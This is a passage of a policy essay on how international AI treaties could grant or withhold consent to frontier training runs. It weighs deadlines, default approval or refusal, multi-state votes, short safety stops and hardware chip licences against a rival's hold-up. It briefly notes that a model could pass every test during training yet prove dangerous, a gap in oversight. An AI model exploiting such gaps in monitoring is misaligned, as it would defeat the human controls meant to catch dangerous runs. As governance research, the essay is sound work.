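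The rule contains almost every protection against hold-up discussed here, but no government has tested it. No member asked for a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had asked for other kinds of mission instead, including in Syria and Britain. A suspected state might also slow an inspection in ways the voting rule doesn't cover. Of the 193 members, 20 had given no proper answer about visas for inspectors, and 51 had not named the airports or other points where inspectors could enter.

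Scher and colleagues took the challenge inspections in their draft from this convention but changed the voting rule, so that each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. While the United States and China are the Council's only members, either could veto an inspection of its own data centres.

Applying the chemical weapons rule to training itself would go too far the other way. A run would start unless three-quarters of a council of other states objected almost at once, which would leave little protection against unsafe training. The rule would work better for inspectors' access, because an unnecessary inspection does an innocent state little harm if inspectors keep its secrets, while an unnecessary training run could harm everyone. If inspectors were in the data centre by default, the two states might also accept a shorter review of each run.

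### Approving a year of training at once

The two governments could agree on a programme once a year instead of ruling on each run. The programme might allow each country four frontier runs up to a certain size, list the permitted methods, and provide for inspectors on site. A developer would then only need to notify the registry before each run, and the reviewers would check that the run was part of the programme.

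The main advantage is timing, because if the governments settled the programme in June for the following year, many companies would not yet have rented chips or hired staff for those runs. A demand over Taiwan would then be closer to a package deal than to a hold-up, since the training state could still change its plans at a modest cost. There would also be fewer occasions to make demands. On the figures in the worked example, one review a year with a four-week deadline would let China extract at most $1 billion, compared with $4 billion from four reviews.

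A yearly programme gives less protection without a deadline, since a refusal would stop a whole year of training. The truce between the United States and China shows how governments can bring unrelated issues, from soybeans to rare earths, into talks over a fixed renewal date. The governments could avoid a sudden stop by approving each programme two years ahead. If they failed to agree in 2030, the programme for 2031 would already be approved, and they would have a year to settle the dispute. Data centres last longer than that, so their owners would still face some risk, as Hawaii's planters did under a seven-year treaty.

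A rival could evade the programme by claiming that a run fell outside it, perhaps because the developer had changed its training method. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this. Its technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer would report each one when making it. A larger change would presumably need a new approval.

Governments would approve runs months before anyone knew much about them, which is a risk to safety. A new method discovered in March could make a run approved the previous June much more dangerous than expected. The programme would therefore need a way to reopen an approval for a new safety reason, and a rival could try to misuse that process.

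### A vote among several states

Suppose seven states, including the United States and China, vote on each frontier run, and four must approve it. China could no longer block an American run alone. It would need three of the other five states to vote against the run with it, and the United States would need three to vote in favor. If one of the five asked for too much in return for its vote, the United States could turn to another.

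This should reduce the concessions needed to win consent, but not eliminate them. The United States gave temporary members of the Security Council much more aid when their votes mattered, and China could make similar offers. The training state and its rival might bid for the votes of countries that had never trained a frontier model. Requiring six votes instead of four would make this worse, because any two states could then block a run together, and each might want something in return for its vote.

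The two powers would also argue over who got the five seats. China would object to Britain and Japan, and the United States to Russia. Countries in neither camp may still depend on American chips or Chinese trade, so five neutral ones would be hard to find. If the rules required every member to attend, a state could block a decision by staying away. Counting only the votes cast would prevent this, but very few states might then decide.

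A wider vote has one safety advantage over a deadline, because if five states with no stake in the race all think a training run is dangerous, their objection is more believable than a rival's. But those states would need experts who could judge the evidence, and most governments have few.

### How the United States emptied the WTO's appeal court

Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required every member's consent, including the loser's. Under the WTO, members now adopt a ruling within 60 days unless a party appeals first or every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) noted the exception for appeals in one case.

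Appeals in WTO disputes go to the Appellate Body. WTO members fill its seven seats by consensus, as is normal for decisions under the dispute procedure, so a single member can keep them empty. The United States has done so for years. According to the EU (2026), the WTO has not guaranteed access to a binding dispute system with an appeal stage since 11 December 2019. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that a proposal from 132 members to start filling the seats failed for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026.

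A state that loses a trade dispute can now escape the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. In February 2026 the United States appealed against a ruling on its tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States blocked new appointments at the same meeting where it appealed. The ruling is not binding until somebody can decide the appeal.

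The United States' stated reason concerns the court itself. It argues that the judges invented obligations members never accepted, and it has listed 56 examples. So this isn't a clear case of issue linkage, but a state with an unrelated demand could use the same method.

In an AI agreement, a state that lost before the technical reviewers could appeal to a panel whose members it had refused to appoint. This tactic would be less useful if reviewers stayed in office until their successors arrived and their decision took effect while an appeal was pending. Some WTO members have set up an interim system of arbitration, but it covers only disputes between governments that have joined it. A similar system in an agreement between two states would work only if the state blocking the appointments joined it.

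### What default approval does to the safety brake

All these rules make a veto less useful for pressuring a rival, but most also make it less effective at stopping dangerous AI. If a training run can go ahead when the reviewer misses a deadline, a dangerous run can go ahead because the reviewer was slow, had too few experts, or didn't know what the developer had left out. A real danger may also fall outside the listed grounds for a veto.

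The main reason to refuse approval by default is that wrongly stopping a run is usually easier to fix than wrongly allowing one. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can pause a run and continue later. A finished model is much harder to take back, because somebody may already have copied it.

Refusal by default also gives the developer a better reason to cooperate. A company that needs explicit approval will want to answer questions fully and early, whereas a company that is approved by default can benefit from giving vague answers until the deadline passes.

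When reviewers can't decide in time, the better default depends on how likely a run is to be dangerous and how much harm each mistake would do. As a rough calculation, suppose that wrongly stopping a harmless run costs $12 billion, the price of leaving the agreement in the worked example, and that a dangerous run would do $1.2 trillion of damage. Refusal is then the better default if more than about one run in a hundred is dangerous. Scher and colleagues are worried about human extinction, so they would want refusal at much lower odds. Someone who thinks that one run in ten thousand is dangerous, and that the damage would be limited, would prefer approval.

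But refusal by default protects people only while the state that wants to train stays in the agreement. If its rival keeps withholding consent because of a tariff dispute, that state may leave and train without inspectors. Default refusal can also make honest warnings less believable, because a rival that is worried about the training and one that wants a tariff cut would both leave the application unsigned.

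A compromise would let the rival stop a run for a short time if it gave evidence of a danger, and then have independent reviewers decide. It could work like this:

1. The rival files written evidence of a danger on the agreed list, such as a test in which the partly trained model helped to design a weapon. The developer saves its work and stops.
2. The reviewers have 14 days to examine the evidence and test the saved model.
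3. If they find a serious danger, the run stays stopped until the developer has dealt with it. If they don't, the run resumes, and the rival pays for the idle chips if its complaint was abusive.
4. If they can't decide, the run stays stopped for one more period of 14 days, after which it resumes under closer monitoring.

The rival could still threaten to use these stops as leverage. But each would last four weeks at most, and if the agreement allowed only two a year, the rival would soon run out of them. The rival would also have to put its evidence before experts, who would learn to distrust a state that complained whenever trade talks went badly.

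The procedure would work badly in two situations. In the first, a government might learn from a spy about a danger and be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source. It could perhaps show the evidence to one or two reviewers with security clearance, if both states trusted them. In the second, a model seems harmless in every test during training but turns out to be dangerous afterwards. The rival would have nothing to file, and the run would go ahead.

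The compromise still requires a choice between the two defaults for cases where the reviewers fail to decide, but that choice affects far fewer runs. The two governments might choose refusal for the largest runs or for new methods, where a mistake could do the most harm, and approval for runs that resemble earlier safe ones.

### Licences that expire and licences that must be revoked

In chips with a built-in lock, an expiring licence works like refusal by default because the chip stops unless the licence is renewed, while a revocable licence works like approval by default because the chip runs until it is ordered to stop. The revocable licence is a less reliable way to stop the chip in an emergency, since the chip's owner can block that order.

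*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that cover a fixed amount of computing, rather than expiring on a date. Once that amount is used, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. If each set of licences covers a tenth of a training run, the developer needs ten approvals, nine of them after it has started spending money. If one set covers the whole run, the developer needs only one approval, before the run begins. This gives the rival far less opportunity for hold-up, but it also gives inspectors fewer chances to stop a run that has gone wrong.

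Reducing a chip's capacity is a useful compromise between stopping it and letting it run at full speed. If a chip ran at half speed during a dispute, the developer would lose about half a week of training for each week without a licence, so the rival could extract roughly half as much. A dangerous run would continue, but inspectors would have more time to notice it.

Developers could also receive licences in advance. The design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) would ideally let a chip store several licences and move from one to the next without interruption. A year's supply would be the hardware equivalent of a yearly programme. It would prevent the rival from cutting the developer off over an unrelated dispute, but would also make it hard to do so for a good reason.

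*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests a default between running and stopping. A chip that missed its regular update could go back to a basic set of rules that every party had permanently approved, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. A deadlock would then stop frontier training but leave many smaller uses running. The rival would keep its veto over large runs, but it could no longer threaten to shut down a hospital's computers.

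If updates needed signatures from four of seven parties, the chip would enforce a vote among several states. With only two states, the rule could require both signatures, which gives each state a veto, or just one, which lets the training state approve its own runs.

It is uncertain whether anyone can build such locks well enough for rivals to trust them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Until chips have such locks, the default will depend on what the treaty requires and whether governments obey it.

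### Rules that AI proposals already contain

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules, and its defaults vary with the subject. If the United States and China both belong to the agreement, a sale of AI chips between them has a "presumption of approval". A sale of chipmaking machines needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which must base its decision on the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the agreement. This limits the grounds for refusal, but no outside body checks the decision.

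The technical body could also give a presumption of approval to certain medium-sized runs that it considers safe, such as those for self-driving cars or medical technology. The reviewer should then approve the run unless there is a reason not to. This is weaker than default approval because the draft sets no date on which the run can start without an answer.

The draft's emergency procedure is its closest equivalent to a short safety stop. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can lower the size limit for training at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either power can therefore end the emergency limit by withholding its consent, whereas withholding consent to an ordinary run blocks the training. This protects developers from a temporary limit becoming permanent, but it could also let a dangerous kind of training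 resume because one government wanted it to.

Some proposals avoid giving a rival any veto. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its own government or an international body before a large training run, and the computing provider confirms this before giving the developer access. The board adds that governments could build a licensing system on top of this. Notification alone doesn't require a rival's consent, but it also doesn't stop a dangerous run.

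The extensions that Aarne and Petrie propose for the rules on locked chips are a limited form of default approval. They protect computing that the rules already allow, but they do not help a developer that needs permission for something new.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that attacks a rival's data centres to stop a dangerous project may not use the attack as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a government or taking resources. The article on training contains no similar ban on withholding approval to win a concession. Such a ban would be easy to add, but would have little effect unless somebody other than the two powers could overrule a refusal.
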